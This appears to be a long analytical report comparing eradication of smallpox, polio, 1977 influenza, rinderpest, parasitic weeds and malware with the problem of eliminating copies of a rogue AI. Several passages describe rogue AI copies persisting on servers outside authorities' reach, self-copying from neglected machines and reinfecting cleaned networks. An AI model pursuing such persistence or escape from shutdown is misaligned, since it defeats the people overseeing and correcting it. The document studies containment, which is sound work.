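The World Health Assembly set 30 June 1999 as the date for destroying the official stocks of smallpox virus, but it has kept postponing the decision. Supporters of destruction argue that an accident at a repository could start an epidemic, and that researchers already have a vaccine and the virus's genome sequence. They also think that once the stocks were gone, the world could treat any possession of the virus as a crime. Opponents want live virus for testing new drugs and vaccines in case the disease returns from an undeclared stock, which destroying the official stocks would not prevent. The two sides disagree mostly about how much the remaining research is worth, and neither knows how many undeclared samples exist.

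In 2018 a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans reported making infectious horsepox virus, a relative of the smallpox virus, without a natural sample. This weakened the case both for destroying the last smallpox stocks and for keeping them. If skilled researchers could remake the virus, destroying the stocks would not put smallpox out of reach for good, but there would also be less reason to keep them as an irreplaceable scientific resource.

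The nearest AI equivalent of a genome sequence is the weights file, which contains everything needed to make a perfect copy. If every copy were gone, somebody with the original code and data could train the model again, but this would cost far more than copying a file and would almost certainly produce different weights. The result would be closer to independent re-emergence than to a restart.

### Monkeys, freezers and disks

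Weights stored on a disk are more like the smallpox virus in the Atlanta freezer than like yellow fever in forest monkeys. The monkeys keep the virus alive and pass it on without anyone's help. The frozen virus infects no one unless somebody opens the freezer or makes a mistake, and stored weights spread nothing until the AI is restarted.

Dormant copies alone would therefore not rule out eradication, any more than the smallpox stocks did. Running copies that the authorities could not reach would rule it out, as the monkeys did for yellow fever. Such copies could, for example, run on servers in a country that refused to cooperate, and keep breaking into networks that defenders had already cleaned. The defenders would then have to keep patching and filtering indefinitely, however many dormant files they deleted.

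A tiny amount of virus from a freezer can infect somebody by accident, while model weights on a disk are unlikely to be loaded by accident. But an administrator who restores a full backup of a server may also restore a program that launches the model at start-up, and could do so without knowing that the model was there. That would be the closest counterpart to the accident in Birmingham.

The damage would depend on how well prepared the world was. In 1978 many people in Britain had some immunity to smallpox, and doctors still had vaccine and experience of the disease. Most people alive today were born after routine vaccination stopped, so an escape now could spread much further, although several governments keep vaccine in reserve. Disbanding defences after the last running copy of a rogue AI had stopped would likewise raise the R of any later restart. Governments could instead keep a small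 team and a tested shutdown plan, as they keep vaccine in reserve, which would cost far less than a permanent campaign.

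## Polio and the influenza of 1977: viruses that returned from laboratories and vaccines

No smallpox epidemic has started from the stocks in Atlanta and Siberia, but other viruses have come back after people thought they were gone. Type 2 poliovirus returned from the vaccine against it and has paralysed more than 4,000 people since 2016, most of them young children. A strain of influenza that disappeared in 1957 reappeared in 1977, almost certainly because somebody kept it in a freezer.

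### How a live vaccine can cause polio

Poliovirus multiplies in the gut and spreads mainly through traces of faeces on hands and in water. There are three types, and immunity to one gives little protection against the others. Most people who catch the virus never feel ill. Type 1 paralyses about one in 200 of the people it infects, and type 2 about one in 2,000. By the time a doctor sees a paralysed child, the virus has usually been spreading for some time, so health workers also test sewage for it.

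When the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) began in 1988, polio was paralysing an estimated 350,000 people a year. An international commission has since certified that two of the three wild types, type 2 and type 3, no longer exist in nature. Laboratories last detected wild type 2 in 1999. Wild type 1 still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

The polio eradication campaign has relied mainly on an oral vaccine of live, weakened virus. The vaccine virus multiplies in a child's gut and produces immunity there, so the child is less likely to spread polio later. The child also sheds vaccine virus for a few weeks, which can immunise other children nearby. The alternative, an injected vaccine of killed virus, protects a child from paralysis, but *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* notes that it does not reduce the amount of virus that infected children shed.

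Vaccine virus can spread from child to child like any other poliovirus. It soon runs out of people to infect if nearly everyone is immune, but otherwise it can keep circulating while copying errors build up in its genes. Some of these errors undo the few mutations that made the virus weak. It can also exchange genetic material with related gut viruses. After enough of these changes, it can paralyse people much as wild polio does, and virologists call it *vaccine-derived*. Type 2 has been the main source of these viruses because its vaccine strain is the least genetically stable of the three, according to *Emergence of vaccine-derived poliovirus strains from the novel oral polio vaccine*.

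The number of copying errors also shows roughly how long a virus has been circulating. *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks* gives a rate of about ten changes a year in the gene for one of the virus's shell proteins. A type 2 virus counts as vaccine-derived once that gene has six differences from the vaccine strain, which takes about seven months. *The African Polio Laboratory Network* reported 22 separate outbreaks in Africa in 2025, whose viruses had between 6 and 72 differences from the vaccine strain. At ten changes a year, the virus with 72 had been circulating for about seven years.

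### The withdrawal of the type 2 vaccine

By 2015 wild type 2 poliovirus no longer existed, but the type 2 part of the oral vaccine was causing more than 90% of vaccine-derived cases. In April 2016 every country that used the oral vaccine switched to a version containing only types 1 and 3. Countries also added a dose of the injected vaccine to their routine schedules to protect children from type 2 paralysis. GPEI kept a separate live type 2 vaccine in reserve for outbreaks.

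The planners expected a few outbreaks from vaccine virus that was already circulating. According to Alleman, Jorba and colleagues (2020), in *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks*, the planners forecast that the number of outbreaks would fall towards zero within four years, assuming that health workers would control each one quickly. Instead, cases rose for several years.

| Year | Wild polio cases (all type 1) | Vaccine-derived cases, type 2 |
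|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 37 | 2 |
| 2017 | 22 | 96 |
| 2018 | 33 | 71 |
| 2019 | 176 | about 370 |
| 2020 | 140 | 1,082 |
| 2021 | 6 | about 680 |
| 2022 | 30 | about 690 |
| 2023 | 12 | 396 |
| 2024 | 99 | 448 |
| 2025 | 52 | 228 |
| 2026 | at least 53 (by 1 December) | at least 109 (by 23 September) |

WHO's *Highlights of New Wild Poliovirus and cVDPV Positives Reported Globally this Week* (2026) gives the wild polio figures for 2018 to 2025 and the vaccine-derived figures for 2023 to 2025. Vaccine-derived types 1 and 3 caused another 134 cases in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 18 in 2025. Wild polio is also rising again in Afghanistan, which had confirmed 42 cases by late October 2026, twice its total for 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Herriman's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026) gives Pakistan's confirmed total as 11 by the start of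 December.

Part of the problem was that health workers had missed some of the virus. According to *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024*, vaccine-derived type 2 virus spread undetected in Borno, in north-eastern Nigeria, during 2015. A sewage sample from March 2016 contained it, but the laboratory result came only in late April, when the worldwide switch was already under way.

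The response to outbreaks then started new ones. Only a live type 2 vaccine could produce the gut immunity needed to stop type 2 from spreading, so health workers had to keep using the vaccine GPEI had just withdrawn. Bigouette, Henderson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks* that if a campaign reached too few children, the vaccine virus could circulate among the rest and turn into a new dangerous strain. This risk grew each year because children born after the switch had no gut immunity to type 2 unless a campaign had reached them.

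In 2019 five unrelated vaccine-derived polio strains appeared in Pakistan. *Impediments to Progress* attributes them to old three-type vaccine that people had apparently kept after the switch and used by mistake. This resembles restarting a dormant copy of an AI. The vials had no effect while refrigerated, and whoever opened them probably did not know the vaccine had been withdrawn three years earlier.

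Most of the new outbreaks were small. *Historical and current spatiotemporal patterns of wild and vaccine-derived poliovirus spread* counted 75 separate type 2 outbreaks between May 2016 and September 2023. The median outbreak had 5 cases, though even 5 cases of type 2 imply something like 10,000 infections. The largest had 578 cases, nearly a fifth of the total, and was still growing. If restarts of a rogue AI followed the same pattern, most would do little damage and a few would cause most of it. A run of small incidents would then be poor evidence that the next one would be small.

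The size of an outbreak depended heavily on where the virus arrived. Yemen had 187 type 2 cases in 2024, and health workers could not run vaccination campaigns in the north because of insecurity and lack of access. In Germany, laboratories found vaccine-derived type 2 virus in 42 sewage samples in 2024 and 2025, but WHO's figures include no paralysed patient there.

The number of cases there would have been without the switch is hard to estimate. *Impediments to Progress* lists type 2 outbreaks from 2014 to 2016, just before the switch, that caused 69 cases in all, far fewer than the outbreaks after it. But the old vaccine would have kept causing outbreaks wherever too few children received it. The switch might have worked with better vaccination beforehand and faster responses afterwards. Evaluators commissioned by GPEI concluded in 2024 that the switch, as carried out, had failed.

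GPEI now plans to be more careful about withdrawing the remaining live vaccine, which contains types 1 and 3. It will do so only after wild type 1 is certified as eradicated and type 2 outbreaks are certified as eliminated, and only if there has been no persistent type 1 or type 3 outbreak in the previous two years. The *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification* (2026), by the Global Commission for Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication, gives a target date of 2031, after extra vaccination campaigns in 46 countries. But at that meeting, in November 2025, the commission thought it "highly unlikely" that wild polio would stop spreading by the end of 2026, and later case counts support that judgment.

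### A more stable vaccine

In March 2021 health workers began using a new live type 2 polio vaccine, nOPV2, against outbreaks. Its designers altered the genes of the weakened virus in the vaccine so that it would need more mutations to become dangerous. They also made it harder for the virus to regain its strength through a single exchange of genes with another virus.

In most places nOPV2 seems to stop outbreaks about as well as the older type 2 vaccine. *Global Impact of Mass Vaccination Campaigns on Circulating Type 2 Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus* compared the two in 13 countries that had used both. It found a statistically significant difference only in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where each campaign with the older vaccine was associated with a fall in cases of about 81%, compared with about 50% for nOPV2. The comparison was not randomised, and Congolese health workers used the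 two vaccines at different times, so the later campaigns may have reached fewer children or faced outbreaks that were harder to control.

The new vaccine, nOPV2, is safer than the old one, but researchers in the Central African Republic found new vaccine-derived strains that had come from it. *Recent emergence of vaccine-derived poliovirus type 2 in Senegal and virus spread* linked another strain to nOPV2. Near Tunisia's border with Algeria, a child with a normal immune system shed the vaccine virus for an unusually long time, according to *Prolonged nOPV2 shedding in an immunocompetent child from Tunisia border with Algeria*.

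Type 2 cases roughly halved between 2024 and 2025, and in August 2026 the WHO Regional Office for Africa announced in *Five African countries end polio outbreaks* (2026) that five countries had stopped their outbreaks. Such progress can reverse quickly. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had 7 type 2 cases in 2025 but 55 in 2026 by 23 September, according to GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026).

Live vaccines resemble new open-weight AI models in that people keep releasing both because they are useful, and either could be the source of a new outbreak after the last one has ended. But a vaccine virus can become dangerous through chance mutations as it passes between children, while a model's weights do not change when someone copies them. Unless an ordinary model already behaved like a rogue AI, somebody would probably have to modify it, or give it tools and instructions that its developer had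 not foreseen, before it became one.

The designers of nOPV2 could look for the mutations that make a vaccine strain dangerous and block the main ones. AI developers can test whether a model can copy itself, but they have no comparable list of everything that later users might do to it. Withdrawing a dangerous model would also leave downloaded copies behind, just as the switch left vaccine virus in people's guts and in refrigerators.

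### People who shed the virus for years

A healthy child stops shedding vaccine virus within weeks. Some people with inherited immune deficiencies cannot clear the infection and shed virus for years. In 2015 British researchers described a man who had been shedding type 2 virus for about 28 years, since his childhood vaccinations. By then the virus had regained the ability to cause paralysis.

In January 2025 a person in Algeria developed paralysis from a type 1 poliovirus that was genetically linked to one from a patient with an immune deficiency. The Global Commission called this the first documented outbreak presumed to have started in such a patient. Investigators found one related sewage sample but no further cases, so the virus does not seem to have spread far.

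These patients are hard to find because many have no symptoms of polio. Pakistan has set up 81 sites to test people with immune deficiencies for the virus. The only antiviral drug available is pocapavir, which doctors can obtain for individual patients but is not approved for general use. Health authorities cannot ethically confine somebody for decades because of an infection, so for now they monitor patients and vaccinate the people around them.

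A patient who sheds virus is more like a forgotten running copy of an AI than a dormant one. An agent on a neglected server might do too little to be noticed but still be able to copy itself elsewhere. Searching disks and backups could miss it, but inspecting the server's activity might find it.

### Facilities that keep poliovirus

Manufacturers of the injected vaccine grow live poliovirus in large quantities before killing it, and some laboratories need the virus for research and testing. WHO sets out its containment rules in the fourth edition of its Global Action Plan for Poliovirus Containment (GAPIV). Countries are supposed to destroy the poliovirus they don't need and keep the rest in a few designated facilities. Each facility must control access, train its staff, treat its waste and prepare for accidents. National authorities audit each facility and can award a certificate of participation,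 then an interim certificate, then a full one.

The number of designated facilities fell from 102 in 30 countries in 2018 to 71 in 21 countries in October 2025. South Africa destroyed the infectious material in its only facility, which left none in WHO's African region. Certification has been slower. Facilities have until the end of 2026 to get a full certificate, but by November 2025 only 3 of the 57 seeking one had received it. GPEI's *Country progress towards poliovirus containment certification* (2026) shows that more had received one by August, including facilities in Canada, France and Hungary. None of the 22 designated facilities in the United States had a full certificate, and the commission had complained in November that it lacked information about them.

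These totals include only facilities that know they have the virus. A hospital might have frozen stool samples from an old diarrhoea study in a country where polio was circulating at the time. Some could contain poliovirus even though nobody tested them for it.

There have been several escapes from vaccine plants:

- **Belgium, 2014.** Staff at a GSK plant in Rixensart accidentally released 45 litres of concentrated live type 3 virus into the sewer. It went through a treatment plant and into a river. Authorities found no resulting infections.
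- **Netherlands, 2017.** Two vaccinated workers at a plant in Bilthoven were present at a spill of wild type 2 virus, and one caught it. The worker stayed in isolation at home until the shedding stopped, 29 days after the accident, and nobody else is known to have caught the virus.
- **Netherlands, 2022.** Routine tests of sewage near facilities that handle poliovirus detected wild type 3, three years after its certified eradication. Investigators traced it to an employee, who isolated until the shedding stopped in January 2023. They found no further spread.

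If about 100 facilities held the virus between 2014 and 2022, three escapes in those nine years work out to one per facility every 300 years. At that rate, 71 facilities would together have an escape about every four years. This rate is a rough minimum, because other escapes may have gone unnoticed or unreported. None of the three led to a known case of paralysis, probably because most people in Belgium and the Netherlands are vaccinated and the authorities responded quickly.

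An earlier incident was more harmful. In 2002 and 2003, doctors in India found a laboratory strain of wild type 2 poliovirus in several paralysed children, although natural wild type 2 had last appeared in 1999. Investigators suspected that the strain came from contaminated vaccine.

A research institute that kept a rogue AI's weights for study would be in a similar position to these facilities. Inspectors could visit to check who had access and whether any computer holding the weights could connect to the internet. Such inspections would probably make an accident less likely, but they would not cover copies on private disks.

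### The influenza of 1977

The H1N1 subtype of influenza A circulated among people from 1918 to 1957, when another subtype, H2N2, replaced it. H1N1 reappeared in north-eastern China in May 1977, reached the Soviet Union by November, and then spread around the world. Most people who fell ill were in their early twenties or younger, because older people had usually been exposed to the virus before 1957 and still had some immunity.

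The genes of the 1977 virus were almost identical to those of strains from about 1950, which is very hard to explain if the virus had been spreading in the meantime. Human influenza viruses typically change by two or three letters of genetic code in every thousand each year. Over 27 years, a genome of about 13,500 letters would collect roughly 700 to 1,100 changes, but virologists found hardly any.

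H1N1 could perhaps have survived unnoticed in a remote human population or in animals, but it would have multiplied there and kept mutating. Unlike the chickenpox virus, influenza viruses cannot lie dormant in a person for decades. Some scientists have suggested that natural ice preserved H1N1, but no one has shown that a virus preserved this way can start an epidemic. Laboratories, however, routinely froze influenza samples, and a frozen virus does not multiply or mutate. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin* estimates from the few differences that the virus got out about a year before anyone detected it.

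How the virus got out is less clear, but it may have escaped through a trial of a live influenza vaccine. In early 1976 a different H1N1 virus, from pigs, infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and researchers in several countries took a new interest in H1N1 vaccines. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* describes a WHO meeting that April, at which experts discussed reports that investigators outside Western Europe planned to develop and test live vaccines made from the New Jersey virus. The experts urged extreme caution because such vaccines might spread.

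Many virus samples from 1977 also grew poorly at higher temperatures, a trait that vaccine developers select for. The American virologist Peter Palese later wrote that a leading Chinese virologist, Chi-Ming Chu, had told him of a trial in which researchers exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1 virus.

None of this is conclusive. The WHO warning concerned vaccines made from the pig virus, not from a 1950 strain. Some of the samples were not sensitive to temperature. Palese's account is second-hand, and no published records would let anyone check the trial's date or the strain it used.

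The other main possibility is a laboratory accident. After the Fort Dix outbreak, researchers had reason to take old H1N1 samples out of storage for comparison, and their younger colleagues would have had no immunity to them. An infected worker could have unknowingly carried the virus home. Scientists at Chinese and Soviet laboratories told WHO at the time that they had not been working with the virus, but anyone responsible for an accident would have had a strong motive to deny it. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the epidemic to an accidental release during laboratory activities, while the article on "frozen" genomes leaves both possibilities open.

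The genetic evidence makes it very likely that people had stored the virus. The evidence seems somewhat stronger for a vaccine trial than for an ordinary laboratory accident, since a trial would explain the temperature-sensitive samples and at least one secondhand account supports it. But without records from the institutions involved, nobody can be confident which it was.

Descendants of the returning virus circulated alongside another subtype, H3N2, until a new H1N1 virus displaced them in 2009. So one release, or a few at about the same time, led to some 32 years of infections.

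A similar mistake in 2005 caused no known infections. That spring, laboratories in 18 countries discovered that kits meant for testing their skills contained H2N2 virus. The kits had carried the virus to far more places than an accident in a single laboratory would have. H2N2 had caused the pandemic of 1957 and had not circulated since 1968, so nobody born after 1968 had been exposed to it. In April the CDC and WHO told the laboratories to destroy the samples.

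A copied weights file is identical to the original whether it has spent ten years on a disk or passed through a thousand computers, so missing mutations would not help investigators work out where a rogue AI had come from. If a known rogue AI reappeared, its weights could show its lineage, but not whether somebody had restarted a dormant copy or a running copy had escaped notice all along. Investigators would need other evidence, such as server logs or the dates in the agent's memory files. The answer would tell them whether to look for an archive or for more running copies.

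### Rinderpest

Rinderpest was a viral disease that killed cattle in enormous numbers. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and international authorities declared the disease eradicated in 2011. At that time more than 40 laboratories in 36 countries still held samples of the virus, according to the veterinary news site MRCVSonline.

The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) tried to identify every country with live virus and persuade it to destroy its stocks, send them to an approved facility or register its own laboratory as one (Bataille and Baron, 2024). A registered laboratory must keep an inventory, accept inspections and ask permission before doing research with the virus. The Sequence and Destroy project lets scientists record a sample's genetic sequence before destroying it, which preserves some of its scientific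 value. The Pirbright Institute in England, which had one of the largest collections, destroyed its last archived samples in 2019.

By 2026, eight facilities were approved to hold material containing rinderpest virus. WOAH's *Designation of Facilities Holding Rinderpest Virus Containing Material to Maintain Global Freedom* (2026), a draft resolution for its member countries, requires each facility to work towards an "ever-reducing inventory". Only vaccines, listed vaccine strains and materials for making vaccine count as essential. The facilities are supposed to destroy everything else, including virus samples from past outbreaks.

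A WOAH (2024) committee report mentions five countries that held rinderpest material outside the approved facilities. Some laboratories may also have samples they have forgotten, as the American laboratory did with its smallpox vials. Still, the number of places known to hold the virus has fallen considerably in fifteen years, and rinderpest has not returned.

This was easier than a search for AI weights would be. Few people have any use for rinderpest virus, keeping it alive requires a freezer, and nearly all the known holders were institutions that answered letters from international organisations. A popular AI model may be useful to millions of people, many of whom would not want to delete it. Rinderpest is a better guide to what could happen if a rogue AI's weights had reached only a few dozen companies and research groups. Investigators might be able to contact all of them, agree which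 copies to keep for study and check that the others had been deleted.

Scientists can destroy a rinderpest sample and keep its genetic sequence, which is safer to store because it cannot infect a cow. AI has no equally good compromise, because a complete record of a model's weights is itself a working copy of the model. Researchers could keep a hash of the weights or records of the model's behaviour, but they could not use these to run new experiments on the model.

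### Fading immunity and lasting patches

A stored virus can become more dangerous as fewer people have immunity to it. Most adults had some immunity to H1N1 in 1950, but by 1977 a generation had grown up without any. The same is happening with type 2 polio. About 130 million children are born each year, so well over a billion people have been born since the 2016 switch. Many of them have had the injected vaccine, but only those reached by outbreak campaigns have had a live type 2 vaccine.

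Software defences do not fade in this way. A computer that has installed the patch for a security flaw usually stays protected, and new computers come with the fix. If a rogue AI had spread through a particular flaw in 2026, a copy restarted in 2036 would probably find far fewer machines with that flaw.

Some devices, however, never receive updates, and an administrator who restores an old backup may bring back the flaw. A more serious problem is that a capable AI can look for new flaws, and later software is sure to contain some. So a patch protects against one method of attack, whereas immunity to a virus protects against most of what that virus can do.

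Some of the protection also depends on people. The engineers who dealt with one outbreak eventually leave, and their replacements may never have practised a shutdown. But training a few thousand specialists is a small job compared with vaccination. Pakistan's third nationwide polio campaign of 2026, scheduled for December, aims to reach more than 45 million children, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026* (2026). A software company can send a patch to that many computers overnight.

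## Witchweed and broomrape: weeds that survive as buried seed

Buried seed can start growing on its own, unlike a frozen virus, which stays in its tube until somebody thaws it. Farmers may kill every weed they can see in a field and find the same weed there years later. This has been the main difficulty in two long campaigns against parasitic weeds. The American campaign has cleared more than 99% of the affected land but is still unfinished after nearly seventy years. The Australian campaign ended in 2012, when the authorities moved from eradication to management.

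### Seed banks

The live seeds in a patch of soil make up its *seed bank*. The University of Nevada, Reno Extension compares this to a bank account, where new seeds are deposits and seeds that germinate, rot or get eaten are withdrawals. A field with no visible plants can still hold many live seeds.

Witchweed (*Striga asiatica*) is a red-flowered plant about a foot tall that attaches to the roots of maize, sorghum and other grasses and takes their water and nutrients. One plant can produce 50,000 seeds as fine as dust. The seeds germinate in response to hormones released by suitable roots, and a seedling dies unless it reaches such a root within a few days. Crops release these hormones to attract helpful fungi, according to the Weed Science Society of America's *New Studies Lift the Veil on Witchweed's Spooky Powers* (2015).

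The seed can stay unnoticed in a field if nothing suitable grows there. In the Weed Science Society of America's *50-Year War Against Witchweed May Be Nearing Its Final Skirmish* (2010), the federal weed official Alan Tasker described parasitic weed seeds that lay dormant in a fallow field for 50 years and sprouted as soon as somebody planted the right crop. Official estimates of how long witchweed seed itself stays alive range from 15 years to more than 20.

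### How long a seed bank takes to run out

Suppose a field contains N seeds, a share s of them survives each year, and no plant adds any more. After t years, N × sᵗ seeds remain on average. This falls to one when

t = ln N / (−ln s),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If 200 witchweed plants have each dropped 50,000 seeds, the field has ten million. With 70% surviving each year, the number falls to about one after 16.1 / 0.357, or roughly 45 years. Even then there is a 63% chance that at least one seed is still alive, and it takes another 13 years to bring that chance down to 1%.

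This is much longer than the official estimates of 15 to 20 years, but the two may be compatible. If researchers buried 1,000 seeds that died at the same rate, only one would be left after about 19 years. A field with ten million seeds is more likely to contain one that lasts much longer. The formula could also overestimate how long seeds survive, since old seeds may die faster than young ones.

Destroying 99% of the seed at the start would shorten the 45 years by only 13. Raising the share of seed lost each year helps more. USDA APHIS's *Witchweed Eradication Program in North and South Carolina* (2020), an assessment by the US agency responsible for plant pests, cites estimates from the programme's manual that leaving a field fallow removes about 30% of the seed, growing soybeans about 55%, and growing cotton about 90%. Soybeans and cotton are "false hosts", whose roots make the seeds germinate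 but cannot support the seedlings. If a farmer could remove 90% every year, it would take seven years to reduce ten million seeds to one.

A single missed plant can add years to the wait. After 30 years at 70% annual survival, about 225 of the ten million seeds remain, with 15 years to go. If one plant then drops 50,000 seeds, the remaining wait goes back up to 30 years. Knapp (2018) warns that plants which reproduce unnoticed can set an eradication "back to zero". Waiting therefore does little good until a campaign stops plants from setting seed.

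### Witchweed in the Carolinas

A graduate student from India recognised witchweed in the Carolinas in the mid-1950s. Congress funded an eradication programme in 1957, mainly to keep the weed out of the Midwestern Corn Belt. Surveyors searched on foot and on horseback, and the programme paid rewards for sightings and penalised people who failed to report the weed. Quarantine rules required farmers to clean the soil off machinery and crops before moving them. Witchweed flowers about two weeks after it emerges, which gave field crews some time to spray it with herbicide before it could set seed.

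They also attacked the buried seed with ethylene, a gas that ripening fruit gives off. Ethylene makes witchweed seeds germinate even when no host is growing nearby, and the seedlings then starve. Robert Eplee, who directed the government's witchweed laboratory, designed tractor-mounted equipment to inject the gas into the soil. *Dr. Robert Eugene Eplee, Sr. Life and Career Highlights* (Westbrooks, Worsham and Musselman, 2018) credits this method with making 99% of viable seeds germinate, though the programme's own manual gives a figure of 90% when crews apply the gas correctly.

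The area under quarantine has fallen from 440,226 acres (about 178,000 hectares) to 2,530, according to USDA APHIS's *PPQ 2025 Annual Report* (2025). A little under half of the remaining area was still infested in 2024. Surveyors no longer found witchweed on the rest but kept checking it.

Clearing the last 1% has been slow. USDA APHIS (2003) had already reported success on 99% of the infested land, under the heading "Eradication Within Reach". North Carolina, which has most of the remaining witchweed, had 1,141 infested acres in 2015 and 941 in 2024. At that pace, the state would need another four decades to clear the rest. The North Carolina Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services' *2024 Annual Report* (2024) gives some reason to expect faster progress. The state awards points to each field as it moves towards release from treatment, and a field needs five points to be released.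 In 2024, 62% of the infested acres had at least three points, up from 46% a year earlier.

Some of the delay comes from land that the programme adds or has to treat again. A rule in the *Federal Register* (2007) added 39 farms to the quarantine. Sampson County had no infested acres in December 2018, according to the North Carolina department's *Witchweed Eradication Project* page, but had 80 in 2023. Inspectors watch fields for ten years after releasing them from treatment, and by 2015 they had found two that were infested again. Both were next to land still under treatment, so the seed may have come from there. In the 2025 financial year, surveyors covered more than 20,000 acres and found four newly infested or reinfested acres.

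Around 2012 the programme cost $800,000 a year, or about $520 for each acre still infested. Westbrooks and colleagues' figures imply total public spending of roughly $240 million between 1957 and 2012. They estimate witchweed could cost Nebraska alone $915 million a year if it destroyed a tenth of the state's maize. They were writing in tribute to a friend and colleague, and their estimate assumes that the weed would reach Nebraska and thrive there. But even a modest chance of such losses would justify the spending.

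The programme calls its goal eradication, but witchweed is common in Africa and Asia. In Dowdle's terms, clearing the Carolinas would count as elimination, and the United States would still have to inspect imports for seed.

### Branched broomrape in South Australia

Branched broomrape has no chlorophyll and lives entirely on the roots of broad-leaved plants. In 1992 it turned up on farmland near Bowhill in South Australia. The state fumigated the site and a few small outbreaks that followed, but wider surveys found far more of the weed. The programme's manager, Philip Warren, gives these figures in PIRSA's *Branched Broomrape Eradication Program 1992-2011*, a history for the state's primary industries department:

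| Survey | Known infestations | Properties affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–99 | 16 | 10 |
| Spring 1999 | 116 | 55 |
| Spring 2000 | 236 | 130 |
| 2010 | 824 | 294 |

Better searching accounts for some of this increase, since grazing animals and herbicides had been hiding the weed. At its height, the programme surveyed about 350,000 hectares every spring. Teams of two walked the fields in rubber boots and plastic overalls, and disinfected their equipment before leaving an infested field. The programme also trained a Labrador called Fudge to find the weed by smell, but retired her because she missed some plants.

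Broomrape spends most of its life underground and sets seed within a few days of emerging, so spraying the plants surveyors could see was futile. Farmers had to kill the host plants in the short period between broomrape attaching to them and emerging. That was manageable in cereal crops, where farmers already controlled broad-leaved weeds, but much harder in pasture.

Nobody found an affordable way to destroy the seed. Methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting gas, worked best, but treating 40 hectares cost about A$700,000. At that price, fumigating all 7,535 hectares known to be infested would have cost about A$130 million, three times what the national programme spent in total. Of the two cheaper chemicals, one killed up to 75% of the seed and the other killed only 30%.

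The programme planned to release a field after 12 years without broomrape. But in an experiment on loamy soil, nearly all the seed was still alive after four years, and the researchers moved the likely end date to 2035. Even that may have been too early, because if 95% of the seed survived each year, ten million seeds would take more than 300 years to fall to one.

In 2011 DNA analysis showed that the weed was a less aggressive relative of the species officials had feared. This fitted field observations that it grew mostly on wild daisies and never caused significant crop losses. An independent review then concluded that eradication was no longer technically feasible with the money available, although four reviews between 2003 and 2008 had concluded that it was feasible. The authorities lifted the quarantine over the two years to June 2014 and left farmers to manage the weed. By 2022 nobody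 had found it in any other part of the state, and it had caused no known trouble in export markets.

The Americans had a practical way to empty the seed bank and more time than the Australians to kill each plant before it seeded. They also had a stronger reason to persist, because witchweed threatened their country's most valuable crop. Lack of money does not explain the different outcomes very well, since the Australian programme had more than A$4 million a year, several times the American budget in 2012.

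### Infested area and signs of progress

The chance of eradicating a weed also depends on the size of the infestation. Rejmánek and Pitcairn (2002), in *When Is Eradication of Exotic Pest Plants a Realistic Goal?*, examined eradication attempts in California. The attempts usually succeeded on infestations smaller than one hectare, but only about a third succeeded on those between 1 and 100 hectares, and about a quarter on those between 100 and 1,000. Costs rose so steeply with area that Rejmánek and Pitcairn thought eradication unlikely above 1,000 hectares.

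The Australian weed scientist F. D. Panetta and a New Zealand colleague, Timmins, treated the 1,000-hectare limit as a guide to the area people have to search, which can be far larger than the area they treat. In South Australia the searched area was 350 times the limit. In *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions*, they add that people must remove a weed faster than it increases at every density. A campaign can easily remove it fast enough while it is common, but fail once only a few scattered plants are left.

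Panetta also studied how to tell whether a campaign is on course before it has run for decades. One measure is whether surveyors have found the full extent of the weed, and another is how long each known site has been free of it. Panetta and Lawes (2007), in *Evaluation of the Australian branched broomrape (Orobanche ramosa) eradication program*, plotted two such measures against each other. A programme that keeps finding new sites, as South Australia's did, cannot be close to finishing, however well it treats the old ones.

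A later model, from *Estimating and influencing the duration of weed eradication programmes* (Panetta, 2011), treats each site as active or under monitoring, and moves it back to active if the weed reappears. It predicted that eradicating branched broomrape would take at least 22 years. The average prediction based on the programme's record up to 2008 was 62 years. Preventing sites from becoming active again would have shortened the programme the most.

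Nobody can be certain that the last seed is dead. Regan, McCarthy and colleagues, in *Optimal eradication*, call such certainty "fanciful" and propose ending the search when another survey would cost more than it is expected to save. Suppose the first survey has a one in two chance of finding the weed, and each survey that finds nothing halves the chance for the next. If a survey costs $1,000 and finding the weed saves $1 million, the ninth survey is expected to save about $1,950 and the tenth about $980, so the search should end after nine surveys that find nothing. If finding the weed saved $1 billion, the search should end after nineteen.

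### Buried seed and stored weights

This reasoning works for weeds because live seed tends to germinate when a host grows nearby, so a survey that finds no weeds is evidence that little seed is left. A search that found no running copies of a rogue AI would be much weaker evidence about dormant ones, because a dormant copy can't start itself and perhaps nobody has tried to start one yet.

For the same reason, nothing works on dormant copies the way ethylene works on witchweed seeds. Eplee's machines could make millions of seeds germinate without anyone having to locate them. No signal can make weights on a disconnected disk load themselves, so investigators would have to find the disk or persuade its owner to delete the file. On the other hand, a farmer can make a whole field of witchweed germinate by planting maize, whereas setting up new computers does not restart old models.

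Seeds also die in the ground, while a model's weights stay unchanged for as long as someone maintains the storage, even if newer models make them less useful. Buried seeds cannot multiply, so killing every weed before it flowers ends the supply of new seed. But anyone who has a rogue AI's file can copy it without running it, so dormant copies could still multiply after every running copy was shut down.

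Investigators could themselves add to the number of copies. South Australia's surveyors washed their equipment to avoid carrying seed into clean fields. Police who seize a computer normally copy its entire disk as evidence, and their own systems may back up that copy. If the disk held a rogue AI's weights, police would need rules for storing these copies and eventually deleting them.

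## Zeus, Mirai and PlugX: malware that outlasted its operators

Police and security companies have spent more than two decades removing malware from other people's computers. Malware is as easy to copy and store as a model's weights. With Zeus, Mirai and PlugX, the authorities cleaned many machines or cut them off from the people controlling them, but the malware or its descendants survived.

### Infections, operators and code

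Malware often turns computers into a *botnet*, a group of infected machines that take orders from an operator, usually through a command server. Seizing the server cuts the operator off but leaves the machines infected.

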